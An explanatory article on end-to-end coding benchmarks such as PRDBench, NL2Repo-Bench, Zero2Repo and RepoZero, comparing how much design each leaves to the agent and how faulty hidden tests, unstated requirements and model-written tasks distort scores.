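# Testing whether coding agents can build a whole project from a requirements document

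## What an end-to-end coding test asks of an agent

An end-to-end coding test measures whether an AI system can build a complete program from a written description. The system starts with a document and an empty folder and must deliver a project that someone else can install and run. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or another AI system, then checks the project against the document. Most earlier coding tests set much smaller tasks, in which the system wrote a single function or fixed a bug in an existing program. People now use these systems to build software from scratch, and scores on small repairs are weak evidence of how well they do that.

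### Basic terms

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code through tools over many steps. The model only takes in and produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to run the commands it requests, return the output and decide when the session ends. Codex and Claude Code are widely used harnesses. A test of an agent is always a test of the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GPT-6 Astra on the same 17 projects in two harnesses, and it completed 15 in Codex but 12 in the other. The paper reports one run per task, so chance may account for part of the gap.

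A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, which lets people compare agents. Coding benchmarks mostly grade with tests, which are small programs. A unit test calls one part of the software with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. An acceptance test checks the software as a whole, for instance by running the commands a user would type. Hidden tests are those the agent cannot see while it works.

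A product requirements document (PRD) describes what a piece of software must do, for whom and with what data. An interface is the set of names, arguments, commands and return values through which a user, a test or other code uses a program. An agent may need to know both, as in Zero2Repo's Tomlparse task, where the project is a parser, a program that turns text in a particular format into data. The PRD requires that callers can supply their own converter for decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers. Many designs would satisfy that requirement, but a test has to call something by name, so the agent also receives an interface contract, which fixes the public interface and leaves the internal structure open. The contract specifies a function `loads` with an optional argument `parse_float`. The hidden tests pass `Decimal`, Python's exact decimal type, as `parse_float` and check that 0.1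 comes out as exactly 0.1.

Researchers use the word "scaffold" for two different things. Many mean the software around the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, applies it to the control loop, tool definitions and other code around a model, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the instructions and tool descriptions (scaffolding) from the loop that runs the model (harness), but acknowledges that many such terms have no agreed definition. In work on whole projects, "scaffold" can also mean the reference code that a benchmark's designers hold for a task, with its files, modules and interfaces. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation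 and Evaluation*, which describes deleting the scaffold before the agent starts work on their benchmark, PRDBench. A reader who took "scaffold" in the first sense would think the agent had no tools. Using "harness" for the software around the model and "scaffold" only for the reference code avoids this confusion.

### What an issue-fixing task supplies

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known issue-fixing benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. An issue is a bug report or feature request filed with a project. The researchers looked for issues that programmers had resolved by changing the code, and kept a case only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks out of roughly 90,000 candidate changes.

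In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the complete codebase as it stood before the repair. It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes only if the patch resolves the issue, while the second group passed before the patch and must still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

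One of the smaller tasks comes from an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames that end in a line break because the two classes that check usernames used a pattern ending in `$`, which allows a final line break. The original fix changed two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which does not allow one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the patch.

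Everything around those two lines exists before the agent starts. Django's developers had divided the framework into modules, put the username rules in a file of validators, chosen the packages Django depends on, and written the configuration that builds and installs it. They had also named the two classes, so an agent that edits them in place keeps the names the tests use. The issue identifies those classes and the faulty pattern, so the agent has little searching left to do.

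Other issues give less help, and finding the code to change can be hard. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average human repair changes 33 lines. The 2023 experiments used a keyword search to select the files shown to the model, and at one common setting it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files instead, the score of Claude 2, the best model of the time, rose from about 2% to 4.8%. Removing most of the code that did not need editing raised it further, but only to 5.9%, so most failures had some cause other than not finding the right code.

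A task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, illustrates one such cause. The issue quoted the suspect code and the model edited the correct function, but it failed because its version ignored a configuration setting. The human programmer had copied how a neighbouring function handled that setting. An agent that starts in an empty folder has none of the worked examples that a mature codebase provides.

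### What the agent has to decide when it builds everything

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) lists questions that a programmer answers before writing any code: which language and build system to use, how to organise the codebase, which data structures should represent the main entities, and how the program should detect and report errors. The benchmark gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and the agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Agents face much the same decisions in benchmarks that start from written requirements.

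The agent must decide early how many files to write and what belongs in each. The original projects behind ProgramBench have a median of 50 code files, but the models that Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested tended to put everything in one large file. Their tests run the finished program and compare its behaviour with the original's, so a poor layout can lower the score only if it causes a bug.

An agent can name things as it likes inside the project, as long as it uses the names consistently across modules, but any name the tests call has to match exactly. In one task from an issue-fixing benchmark, the agent has to fix a tool that ignores type annotations when it draws diagrams of Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct repair under any other name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found that 35.5% had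 tests that enforce unstated details like this. It had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate across the whole benchmark may well be lower. But each of those tasks involved only a small addition to existing code. An agent building a whole project has to choose every name it isn't given, so there are many more chances for a mismatch.

Dependencies and packaging determine whether the project runs on a machine other than the agent's own. Dependencies are the outside packages that a program needs, in versions that work together. Packaging is the configuration that another machine uses to install and start the program. A project can run during the session and fail afterwards because the agent installed something outside the project folder. In Zero2Repo, the grader copies only that folder into a fresh environment with no network connection, and it neither installs missing packages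 nor builds the program. Yang, Shi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier benchmark, NL2Repo-Bench, in which the grader restores the original project's packaging before it runs the tests. Both benchmarks begin with an empty folder, but an agent's packaging mistakes count in Zero2Repo and mostly don't in NL2Repo-Bench.

Integration means making the parts of a project work together. An agent that repairs Django can rely on thousands of connections that other people have already tested, but an agent that builds a project writes both sides of every connection, often hours apart. A bad early choice affects all the code that depends on it, and the agent has to discover such errors from the output of its own commands. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) reports that typical failures include loss of consistency across the architecture and fragile handling of dependencies.

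The agent also has to judge when the work is finished. When it fixes a reported issue, it can reproduce the fault, apply a patch and check that the fault is gone. A long requirements document has no comparable signal, so the agent must go back through it, work out what each requirement means in practice, and write its own tests for features it may have misunderstood. *NL2Repo-Bench* found that agents often stopped too early out of overconfidence. Zero2Repo makes the decision explicit by requiring the agent to create a particular file to submit its work, and a session that ends without that file scores zero.

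### From single functions to whole projects

The earliest of these tests left the model almost nothing to design. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), consists of 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the first line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the body, and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check it.

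SWE-bench moved coding tests into real codebases in 2023. The best result at first was Claude 2's 1.96%. By February 2026 the best models solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks reviewed by human engineers. OpenAI then stopped reporting the score, because many tests rejected correct answers and the leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. High scores gave researchers one reason to try larger tasks, but those tasks could be broken in the same way. A common fault was a prompt that left out something the hidden tests enforced, and a specification for a whole project has far more to leave out.

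*DevBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already moved towards testing whole projects. It took 22 small repositories in Python, C/C++, Java and JavaScript, and provided design documents written for each. It divided development into five stages: software design, environment setup, implementation, acceptance testing and unit testing. The model started from a product requirements document (PRD), as it does in today's end-to-end tests. In the design stage, it drew diagrams of the program's classes and the messages between them, and proposed a file tree. Another language model graded these designs because they can't be run and tested like code.

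At each of the five stages, however, the model received reference documents instead of its own earlier output. A model that had produced a poor design therefore started the implementation stage with a good one, including class diagrams and a list of files to write. It then wrote those files one at a time, in an order based on a dependency graph prepared in advance. Even with this help and a round of corrections based on error messages, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, passed 8.9% of the acceptance tests and 4.2% of the unit tests. These results date from early 2024 and do not indicate how current models would perform.

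Testing each stage separately makes failures easier to diagnose. If a model is given a sound design and fails at implementation, the design did not cause the failure. But separate stages don't show whether the model can handle the consequences of its own earlier decisions, such as a file layout that makes a later feature awkward to add. Li and colleagues noted that their framework could also run end to end, with each stage feeding the next. They kept the separate stages when they renamed the benchmark DevEval in a later version of the paper, *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (2024).

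Later benchmarks dropped the stages and required the finished project, though they differ in how much structure they provide. In Commit0, the agent completes a Python library from a skeleton that has the files and function signatures but not the function bodies. NL2Repo-Bench describes its task as starting from only a requirements document and an empty workspace, with the agent designing the architecture on its own. *Repo0* (2026), which presents a method for generating repositories, objects that those requirements documents include the original project's architecture and a detailed account of its modules. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the workspace can be empty even if the requirements document contains most of the design.

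PRDBench raises the same difficulty in another form, because its designers delete the scaffold code but keep the checks they wrote against it. The requirements, the interface contract and the checks may still guide the agent towards the original design. A score could therefore measure the agent's ability to design software or its ability to fill in a design that somebody else has already made.

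## Writing the requirements document and the checks

Each task needs a document describing what to build and a set of checks for whether the agent has built it. The two must match, because a capable agent can fail a check for something the document leaves out, and any agent can skip an unchecked requirement without being penalized. Designers either start with a request for new software or work back from existing code. PRDBench takes the first approach, going from the request to a document and then to code. NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo take the second, writing documents from which an agent could rebuild open-source projects that people already use.

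### From a request to a project

Fu and colleagues took their initial requests from users of AI product-building platforms and from academic projects and theses. They kept a request only if a programmer could fulfill it entirely in Python and the data was publicly available. From these they chose 50 tasks in 20 domains, including at least one from each of several less common domains.

In the first step, a language model or coding agent, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Code, expands the request into a PRD with an overview, functional requirements and data requirements. The PRDs average 105 lines. One describes a system that chooses sites for logistics centres to supply McDonald's restaurants in Anhui, a province in eastern China. The system must combine the centroid method, which finds a central point among the restaurants, with K-means clustering, which groups nearby restaurants together.

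GPT-4.1 then drafts an outline of the checks from the PRD. Each check follows Arrange-Act-Assert, a common pattern for tests. "Arrange" puts the files and settings in place, "Act" runs the program, and "Assert" compares the result with the expected one. One check for the logistics task requires a spreadsheet of coordinates, runs a test on the centroid, and asserts that it lies between longitudes 115 and 120 and latitudes 30 and 35, roughly where Anhui is.

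At this point the check is only a description. In the second step, a coding agent writes the scaffold, with its modules and interfaces. An agent then turns the outline into the criteria scheme, which gives every check a command to run and an expected result. The centroid check becomes a call to pytest, a widely used Python test runner. Another check runs `python src/centroid.py` on the spreadsheet, which should produce a scatter plot with the restaurants in blue, the centroid in red, labelled axes and a legend. The 50 tasks have about 1,260 checks in total, or roughly 25 each.

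Human annotators join at the third step, where they run each command against the scaffold to see whether the interface works and the expected output fits the PRD. They don't write code or checks. They describe any faults they find, and in the fourth step the agent revises the scaffold or the criteria scheme and the annotators run everything again. This repeats until every fault they found is resolved. The work takes an average of eight hours per project.

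Fu and colleagues argue that undergraduate-level knowledge of computing is enough to build the tasks. The seven people who built them included graduates in health service management and in economics and trade, which supports the claim that a benchmark doesn't need a specialist for every domain. But all seven had worked as developers for one to ten years, so it is less clear that a beginner could do it.

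### Why the author needs a scaffold

The designers write the scaffold so that tests have something to run against, but the agent under test never receives it. A requirement to calculate a centroid doesn't specify a file name such as `src/centroid.py`, so in PRDBench that name comes from the scaffold. Until code with that name exists, nobody can check whether the command works, the spreadsheet loads or the plot has a legend.

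Running the checks also exposes small mistakes that are easy to miss when reading them. In the paper's logistics task, one check looks for a file name ending in `coordinate.xlsx` and the next for one ending in `coordintate.xlsx`. This may be just a typo in the figure, but in a real task one of the two checks would fail for every agent. The scaffold's output saves annotators time too, because they can compare it with the PRD instead of working out the right answer from scratch.

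A scaffold is only limited evidence that the checks work. Fu and colleagues accepted scaffolds that got complex algorithms partly wrong, as long as the errors didn't interfere with annotation. A check on one of those algorithms may have the right command and file names even though nobody has seen it pass on correct code.

Even a perfect scaffold can show only that a check accepts good work, not that it rejects bad work. The centroid check allows any point in a box about 500 kilometres across, so a program that ignored the restaurants and always answered "longitude 117, latitude 32" would fall inside it. Testing the checks on deliberately broken code would reveal a gap like this, but PRDBench's published steps don't include such a test.

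### From a project to a document

A designer who works backwards starts with working code and tests that pass on it, both of which PRDBench has to create. *NL2Repo-Bench* uses 104 Python libraries from GitHub, each with 300 to 120,000 lines of code, at least ten stars (GitHub users' marks of approval) and some activity in the past three years. Annotators install each library, run its tests, and drop any that don't pass them all.

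They then work backward from the library's code to write the document. A program parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and uses the tree to list every class, function and constant with its arguments and location. Annotators describe each item, including its purpose, inputs and return value. They may use AI tools to draft the text, but they have to check every detail against the source code. They also add a project summary, the dependencies, the directory layout and the import paths from the test files. The documents average about 18,800 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

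The scan matters because NL2Repo-Bench grades with each library's own tests, and an agent has almost no chance of passing a test that calls a function the document omits. A further scan therefore confirms that every core function appears in the document with the right signature. But a scan compares only names and arguments, so it can't detect when a description omits how a function handles an empty list. To catch faults like that, the benchmark relies on Python experts who read the documents and on trial runs by strong coding agents. A senior engineer reviews the tests that fail in those runs and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault.

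Yang and colleagues, who built Zero2Repo, give more of the work to models and also rewrite the tests. They pin each project to one version so that later changes can't affect the task. Models read the project's code, documentation and tests, then write a PRD made up of feature points, each covering normal use, boundary cases and failures. For example, Tomlparse reads TOML, a configuration format. The feature point on its number converter includes the case where the converter wrongly returns a list. Parsing must then fail with a different error from the one for invalid TOML. The 17 tasks contain 138 feature points.

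The models also rewrite the project's tests to use only the interface contract. Expected answers never come from the agent's own code. For example, to test a library that signs data, the suite calculates the signature independently and compares it with the library's. A reference implementation, which is the original project adapted to the contract, must then pass every test. This serves the same purpose as running PRDBench's checks against the scaffold.

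Zero2Repo then adds adversarial validation, which checks that the tests reject faulty projects. The designers take an implementation that passes and break something that the PRD requires. They also try an empty or hollow project, and one that uses a forbidden shortcut. Each of these must score zero. In every round of validation, a strong coding agent also attempts the task, and reviewers examine the run. The first 11 tasks needed between one and four rounds.

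The rounds revealed defects. One test suite accepted a program that performed input and output although the specification forbade it, and another did not test a rule about status codes. In one environment, the installed tools included the original project, so an agent could have looked up the right behaviour there. Even after adversarial validation, a suite that rejects every broken version the designers tried may accept one they didn't think of.

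Another drawback of working backwards is that the solution is already public. Yang and colleagues therefore rename the projects. The library tomli became Tomlparse, and Click, which programmers use to build command-line programs, became Optlyn. They also remove authors' names and repository addresses, use the new names in the tests, and scan for leftovers with a list of sensitive terms. A model trained on tomli's code may still recognise Tomlparse, which keeps tomli's function `loads` and its argument `parse_float`. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that renaming cannot stop a model from recognising a project or recalling its code.

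### Cost and realism

A Zero2Repo task takes one to two hours of inspection by the authors, while a PRDBench task takes eight hours of annotation. This comparison slightly favors Zero2Repo because its figure excludes the effort of building the pipeline and the cost of running models through several rounds. NL2Repo-Bench probably needed more human work per task than either, since its annotators had to verify a description of every function in a library. All three seem to need much less human work than PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning research. Fu and colleagues report that each PaperBench annotation task took doctoral-level experts several days.

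A PRDBench task begins with something that a person wanted or had to build. Models then produce most of the task, and the scaffold has never had any users, so the requirements may miss awkward cases that appear only in use. Backward tasks include many such cases because they come from software that people have used and corrected, sometimes for many years. However, their requirements documents are less natural, since few people who commission software could describe every boundary case before the software exists.

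The wording of a requirements document can reveal that it was written to test agents. The glossary in Tomlparse's PRD defines "discrimination" as a test's ability to tell a faithful implementation from a hollow one. This term helps whoever writes the tests, but a customer who wanted a parser would have no reason to mention it.

*ICAE-Bench* (2026) also works backwards, deriving a full PRD from a project's verified behaviour, but then deliberately turns it into an incomplete product request and prepares data for a simulated user to go with it. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, defend complete documents, arguing that people first work out a detailed specification with a model's help and only then hand it to a coding agent. Their 186 tasks are meant to test only that second stage. Failures on a benchmark that mixes vague and complete requests will be hard to explain, because a vague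 request tests whether an agent can discover what somebody wants, while a complete one mostly tests whether it can build it.

### Requirements that only the tests reveal

The most damaging fault in a task is a requirement that appears only in the tests. *Relic* (2026) states that a benchmark may hide its test cases but should not hide the task's requirements. If a specification asks for correct handling of JSON, a common data format, any valid JSON file is a fair hidden test. If it asks for JSON and CSV but the tests also include YAML, the designers have added a requirement without telling the agent. They have also done so if the specification asks only for an error log and a test accepts only one exact message.

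The score doesn't show whether an agent failed a test because its program was wrong or because the test required something the document never stated. The second cause becomes apparent when several strong agents fail the same test even though their programs do what the document asks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) studied this problem in issue-fixing tasks in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. One Django issue was about a date selector that crashed when given a very large year. The hidden test requires the exact output `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions. A programmer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, but that solution would fail the test.

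Aggarwal and Hu gave two models from different companies the specification and the tests, but not the original repair. Each model judged whether every reasonable, correct solution would pass, and the researchers flagged a task only if both answers were no. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

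To check whether the failed patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 of the patches, and 61% passed. Some of those were probably wrong, because looser tests also accept incorrect patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between the two rates is large enough to suggest that many of the rejected patches were correct.

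The method needs only a specification and its tests, so a designer could apply it to a requirements document. The pair caught 97% of the faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench but 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, where specifications are longer. A specification for a whole project is usually longer still, so the method may work less well on one.

Ding and colleagues try to prevent the fault by writing the tests first, then the specification. They check the tests one assertion at a time. If an assertion depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, they either state the choice as a requirement or change the test to accept any reasonable alternative. Agents then attempt the task, and a reviewer decides whether the agent or the task caused each failure.

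A final audit covered 744 attempts by four models. In 29 of them (3.9%), a judging model attributed at least one failure to a fault in the task, and 16 of those attempts would have succeeded without the fault. These figures may be too low, because a similar audit had already been used to repair the tasks, and the final audit could miss the same defects.

Ding and colleagues suspect that NL2Repo-Bench has many more such faults. They ran 13 models on it, and all but two fully solved only around 10% of the tasks. Project size probably doesn't explain the low scores, since 72 of the 104 libraries have fewer than about 4,000 lines of code, while the median project behind E2E-SWE has 7,360. The number of tests could explain them. A typical E2E-SWE task has 38 tests, and if a library's own suite has far more, a model has more ways to miss a perfect result.

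An experiment in *NL2Repo-Bench* gives a rough upper limit on how many test failures unstated requirements can explain. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could read all the tests while it worked, the average share it passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%. That gain is about a third of the original failures, and part of it must come from being able to run the tests and correct mistakes, so unstated requirements explain at most about a third. They may matter more for complete solutions, which rose from 3 tasks to 18, because missing a single requirement is enough to make a solution incomplete.

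### Checks that fit one design

A check can also reject a correct program because it is structured differently. The risk is greatest when a benchmark reuses a project's own tests, which were written to maintain that codebase. Ding and colleagues point out that such tests may call private helpers, functions meant only for use inside the project. Another programmer might divide the work differently and never write those functions.

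NL2Repo-Bench documents every function and the directory layout, which makes its tests possible to pass but leaves the agent less of the design to do. The tests in Zero2Repo and E2E-SWE reach the program only through its public interface. PRDBench's checks use names from the scaffold, such as `src/centroid.py`, so an agent can pass them only if it learns or guesses those names.

Tests that fit the reference implementation's design will pass when run on it, but running them on a second correct implementation, written by other people, exposes the fault. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to modernise existing codebases, runs its tests on the original program and, where they exist, on versions in other programming languages. A test that passes on the original but fails on another version probably depends on how the original was built.

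A newly invented project has no second version, so its designers have to rely on attempts by different agents or on careful reading instead. E2E-SWE limits what each of its reviewing agents can read. One compares the specification with the tests but can't see the original code, so it can't fill a gap in the specification with knowledge that the agent under test won't have.

### Documents written by the kind of model under test

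Claude Code helps write PRDBench's tasks and is also one of the agents the benchmark tests. A model might find documents in its own style easier to follow, or choose the same file names and default values as the model that wrote the scaffold. Either could raise its score without it being any better at building software.

Studies in other fields have found evidence of such an advantage. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models create translation benchmarks and found that each model ranked itself first on its own benchmark. Both the test texts and the models' grading contributed, and the pattern also appeared in open-ended chat. *Silencer* (2025) reports the same tendency on mathematics and language-understanding questions, with average self-bias of 0.103 and 0.058 on its own measure. These results may not apply to software. Tests that only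 run the code remove the bias from grading, but not any bias from the requirements document.

None of the checks described so far would expose this fault. One family of models can still have an advantage when the reference implementation passes, the broken versions fail and every requirement is in the document. The ranking would then change when a different model writes the tasks. A designer can test for this by having a second family of models write some of the PRDs and scaffolds from the same requests, then running all the agents on both sets. More varied source texts only partly reduced the bias in Xu and colleagues' translation tests.

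Trial runs can bring the bias back if the designers use only one agent, because they will clarify the passages that confuse that agent and may miss the ones that confuse other agents.

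## Removing the scaffold and deciding what the agent still sees

Fu and colleagues delete the scaffold once the annotators have no more faults to report, as the fifth and last step in building a PRDBench task. They keep the PRD, the criteria scheme, the test files and any data the program needs. They argue that without the reference code, an agent must write the project from scratch, so the benchmark can assess its ability to develop software from end to end.

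The agent has to write all the code, but how much of the design it has to do depends on which of the remaining files it may read. Fu and colleagues print the agent's instructions in an appendix.

### What PRDBench's agents read

In the main mode, the instructions direct the agent to the PRD and the criteria scheme, a file called `detailed_test_plan.json`. The agent must implement every requirement in the PRD and follow the test plan closely enough that the checks run on its project without changes, which means matching the interfaces that the commands use. Elsewhere, Fu and colleagues describe the task as implementing the project "based on the existing interfaces", which come from the scaffold.

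The agent can also see the test code. Agents have the most trouble fixing failures in unit tests, which make up 409 of the 1,262 checks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to read and understand the test function first.

One command in the judge agent's instructions shows how much a check can reveal. It is for a task on the SIR model, which simulates an epidemic by dividing a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The command runs `from models.sir_model import SIRModel`, creates a model without arguments, calls `run_simulation()`, and keeps only the output lines that contain "Basic regeneration number" or "R0".

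An agent can infer from this line that the project needs a folder called `models`, a file called `sir_model.py` and a class called `SIRModel` with default parameters, and that the simulation must print its results as well as calculate them. The line also gives the wording that the check requires, in which "regeneration" looks like a mistranslation of "reproduction". R0 is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people infected by one case in a population without immunity. A program that printed "basic reproduction number: 0.5" would be correct but would fail the check. The accompanying description also gives the formula and the answer for the default parameters, 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

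The names affect the score. The judge must run each command exactly as written, without correcting even an obvious typo, and it awards zero, one or two points. If a name is wrong, the import fails before the program can produce anything, so even code that would have given the right answer earns zero. A wrong answer under the right name earns one point. Names can also affect whether a revision helps. In a second round, agents revise their projects after receiving a report on their failed checks. Codex's average score fell from 56.2% to 50.2% in that round, which Fu and colleagues attribute to interfaces that became inconsistent during the revision.

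Fu and colleagues classify the SIR check as a shell interaction, the largest category, with 729 checks. Its command bypasses the program's menus and calls a class directly, although the label suggests a test that uses the program as a person would. The number of shell interactions is therefore a poor guide to how many checks don't depend on the program's internal design.

Checks that go through the menus constrain a different part of the design, the menu layout. In a task on Huffman coding, a compression method that gives common symbols shorter codes, the judge selects option 3 in the main menu and should see a submenu with three particular entries. A programmer working from the requirements alone might have put the export functions under another number or avoided menus. Another check in the same task runs `test_generate_huffman_codes` from a file in the project's `src/tests` folder, so the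 checks also influence how the agent names its tests.

The agent still chooses the helper functions, the data structures and how data passes between modules, and it designs any module that no check mentions. In a later version of the paper, the agents wrote an average of between about 1,700 and 6,200 lines per project, depending on the agent, and about 25 checks cannot determine the structure of that much code. The main mode tests whether an agent can complete a partly visible design in which only the visible part earns points.

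Fu and colleagues also ran a mode called free development, in which the agent receives only the PRD. The agent must design the process flows and interfaces itself, so that a user can reach every function from the command line. The language is still Python, and the PRD contains some design. For the logistics task, the PRD names the algorithms to use and has a section headed "Data Management Module", which suggests at least one division of the code.

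### What other benchmarks supply

All benchmarks of this kind withhold the original source code, but they differ in how much they reveal about it. In *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the specification of a library's public functions and must reproduce their behaviour in another programming language. The table compares RepoZero with the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Tests it can see | Design decisions already made |
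|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | API specification and skeleton of a library | Feedback from tests as it works | Files, classes and function signatures |
| *NL2Repo-Bench* | Long requirements document | None | Files, classes, function signatures and dependencies |
| PRDBench, main mode | PRD, criteria scheme, test files and data | All | Python, and every name or menu that a check uses |
| RepoZero | API specification, entry point and four examples | Four of about 40 per task | Language, public functions and exact output |
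| Zero2Repo | PRD and interface contract | None | Language, public names, arguments, return values and error types |
| ProgramBench | Documentation and a program it can run but not read | None, but it can try any input on the original | Commands, options and exact output |
| PRDBench, free development | PRD | None | Python, and use from the command line |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions through which other code uses a library. The rows are ordered roughly from most structure to least, not by difficulty. ProgramBench lets the agent organise the code as it likes, and its tasks also include rebuilding FFmpeg, a very large video-processing program.

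Commit0 dates from 2024, and later designers often contrast their benchmarks with it. Its skeletons come from 54 Python libraries, and the score is the share of a library's original tests that pass, according to Yang, Lieret and colleagues. The agent can also run tests and use the results as it works, which Yang, Shi and colleagues list as one of the differences from Zero2Repo. Filling in a whole library takes substantial programming, but the agent doesn't have to decide which modules exist, what each function does or what arguments it takes.

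*NL2Repo-Bench* claims to depart from this approach, with "no scaffolding or signatures". But its requirements document contains both the directory layout and the signatures, and according to the benchmark's guide for annotators, the file list is there so that the model can reproduce the same structure. Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that the agent is still filling in a skeleton, which it receives as text.

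Turning that text back into files does add work. Many projects in the NL2Repo-Bench experiments failed because one module could not import another, for instance because the agent had left out the file that marks a folder as a Python package. An agent that starts from a skeleton has fewer chances to make that mistake. But the document had already determined where everything belonged, so the mistake is one of execution.

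### RepoZero: a known interface in a different language

RepoZero has 400 tasks that ask the agent to reimplement Python code in JavaScript and 200 that ask it to reimplement C or C++ code in Rust. Each task begins with a test file that makes one to 20 calls to a library. A model proposes inputs for the file, and the designers run the original code 20 times on each input and drop any input that causes an error or gives varying output. About 40 cases per task remain. The agent sees four of them, with the correct outputs, and may not use outside packages or call the original language from the new one.

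A task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's character for character. This makes grading simple, but it also tests details that have little to do with the library. For example, Python prints the floating-point number one as `1.0`, while JavaScript prints `1`. The agent has to work out such differences from the specification and the four examples.

In the May 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, solving 54.7% of the JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the Rust tasks in the better of two harnesses. The weakest model, Ernie 5.0, solved around 20% of the JavaScript tasks. About 40% of the programs that ran gave different output from the original's, and some failed even on the examples in the prompt. These figures predate the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in Zero2Repo's results, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score.

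Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the agent more information. A second agent wrote new test cases, ran the original library to get the right answers, and sent any mismatches back to the first agent to fix. After two rounds, DeepSeek V3.1's score on the JavaScript tasks rose from 26.1% to 42.9% in one harness and from 43.8% to 52.1% in the other. Some of the gain probably came from the extra testing and revision alone. But each new case also revealed behaviour that four examples could not cover, so the original scores partly reflect how little information the agent had.

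RepoZero lets the agent structure its code freely, but the tasks may not require much use of that freedom. Although the chosen libraries are too complex for a single file, each task exercises only the parts of a library needed for its 20 or fewer calls. An agent could pass by building only those parts, which is a smaller design problem than building the whole library.

### One parser at each level

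The Tomlparse task from Zero2Repo is small enough to show what changes as the starting material changes. Callers of this parser can supply their own converter for decimal numbers, so that 0.1 comes out as an exact decimal. Suppose that the original handles numbers in a file called `numbers.py`, with a helper function `parse_number(text, position, parse_float)`. (These two names are invented for the example.)

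With a skeleton, the agent opens `numbers.py` and finds the signature of `parse_number` above an empty body. The converter is the third argument, so the agent can see that the original code passes it from function to function. The agent only has to write the code that reads the digits and applies the converter. With a document like those in NL2Repo-Bench, the agent gets the same file name and signature from the document and creates the file itself.

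In PRDBench's main mode, the agent would read a PRD and a set of checks. One check might import `loads` from `tomlparse.parser`, pass Python's `Decimal` type as `parse_float` and compare the result with 0.1. From that check, the agent would know the module, the function, the argument and the expected result. It probably wouldn't know about `numbers.py`, and it could put its number-handling code in any file.

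RepoZero's version would specify `loads`, show four inputs with their printed results and require JavaScript. That creates a problem the original programmer never had, since JavaScript has no built-in exact decimal type and the agent is not allowed to import one. The agent would have to write its own or find another way to print the right digits.

In Zero2Repo, the PRD describes a "string-parse entry" and a "float converter", and the interface contract names them `loads` and `parse_float`. The contract also fixes the type of each error, such as `ValueError` when the converter returns a list. The agent decides how many files to write, whether to process the text with a loop or recursion, and where to apply the converter. The requirement still limits the internal design, because the parser has to keep each number's original characters until it passes them to the converter. Converting them to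 binary floating point first would lose information, since that format cannot store 0.1 exactly.

Tomlparse is a library, so ProgramBench could use it only if somebody wrapped it in a program, perhaps one that reads a TOML file and prints JSON. The agent could then run that program on any file and rebuild it in any language. But the task would no longer include the converter, because a user can't pass a Python function to the program from the command line.

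With the PRD alone, the agent would also choose the names. It might write `parse(text, number_type=Decimal)`, which meets the requirement as well as `loads` does, but any test that calls `loads` would fail. The PRD would still specify some of the design, including that the library has one entry point for text and another for binary files.

The next table marks who makes each decision. "Partly" means that the starting material settles some cases and leaves the rest to the agent.

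| Starting material | Language | Files and modules | Public interface | Internal functions | Code inside functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Agent |
| Document with all signatures | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Agent |
| PRD and visible checks | Supplied | Partly | Mostly supplied | Partly | Agent |
| API specification and examples | Supplied | Agent, except the entry point | Supplied | Agent | Agent |
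| PRD and interface contract | Supplied | Agent | Supplied | Agent | Agent |
| Documentation and runnable program | Agent | Agent | Supplied | Agent | Agent |
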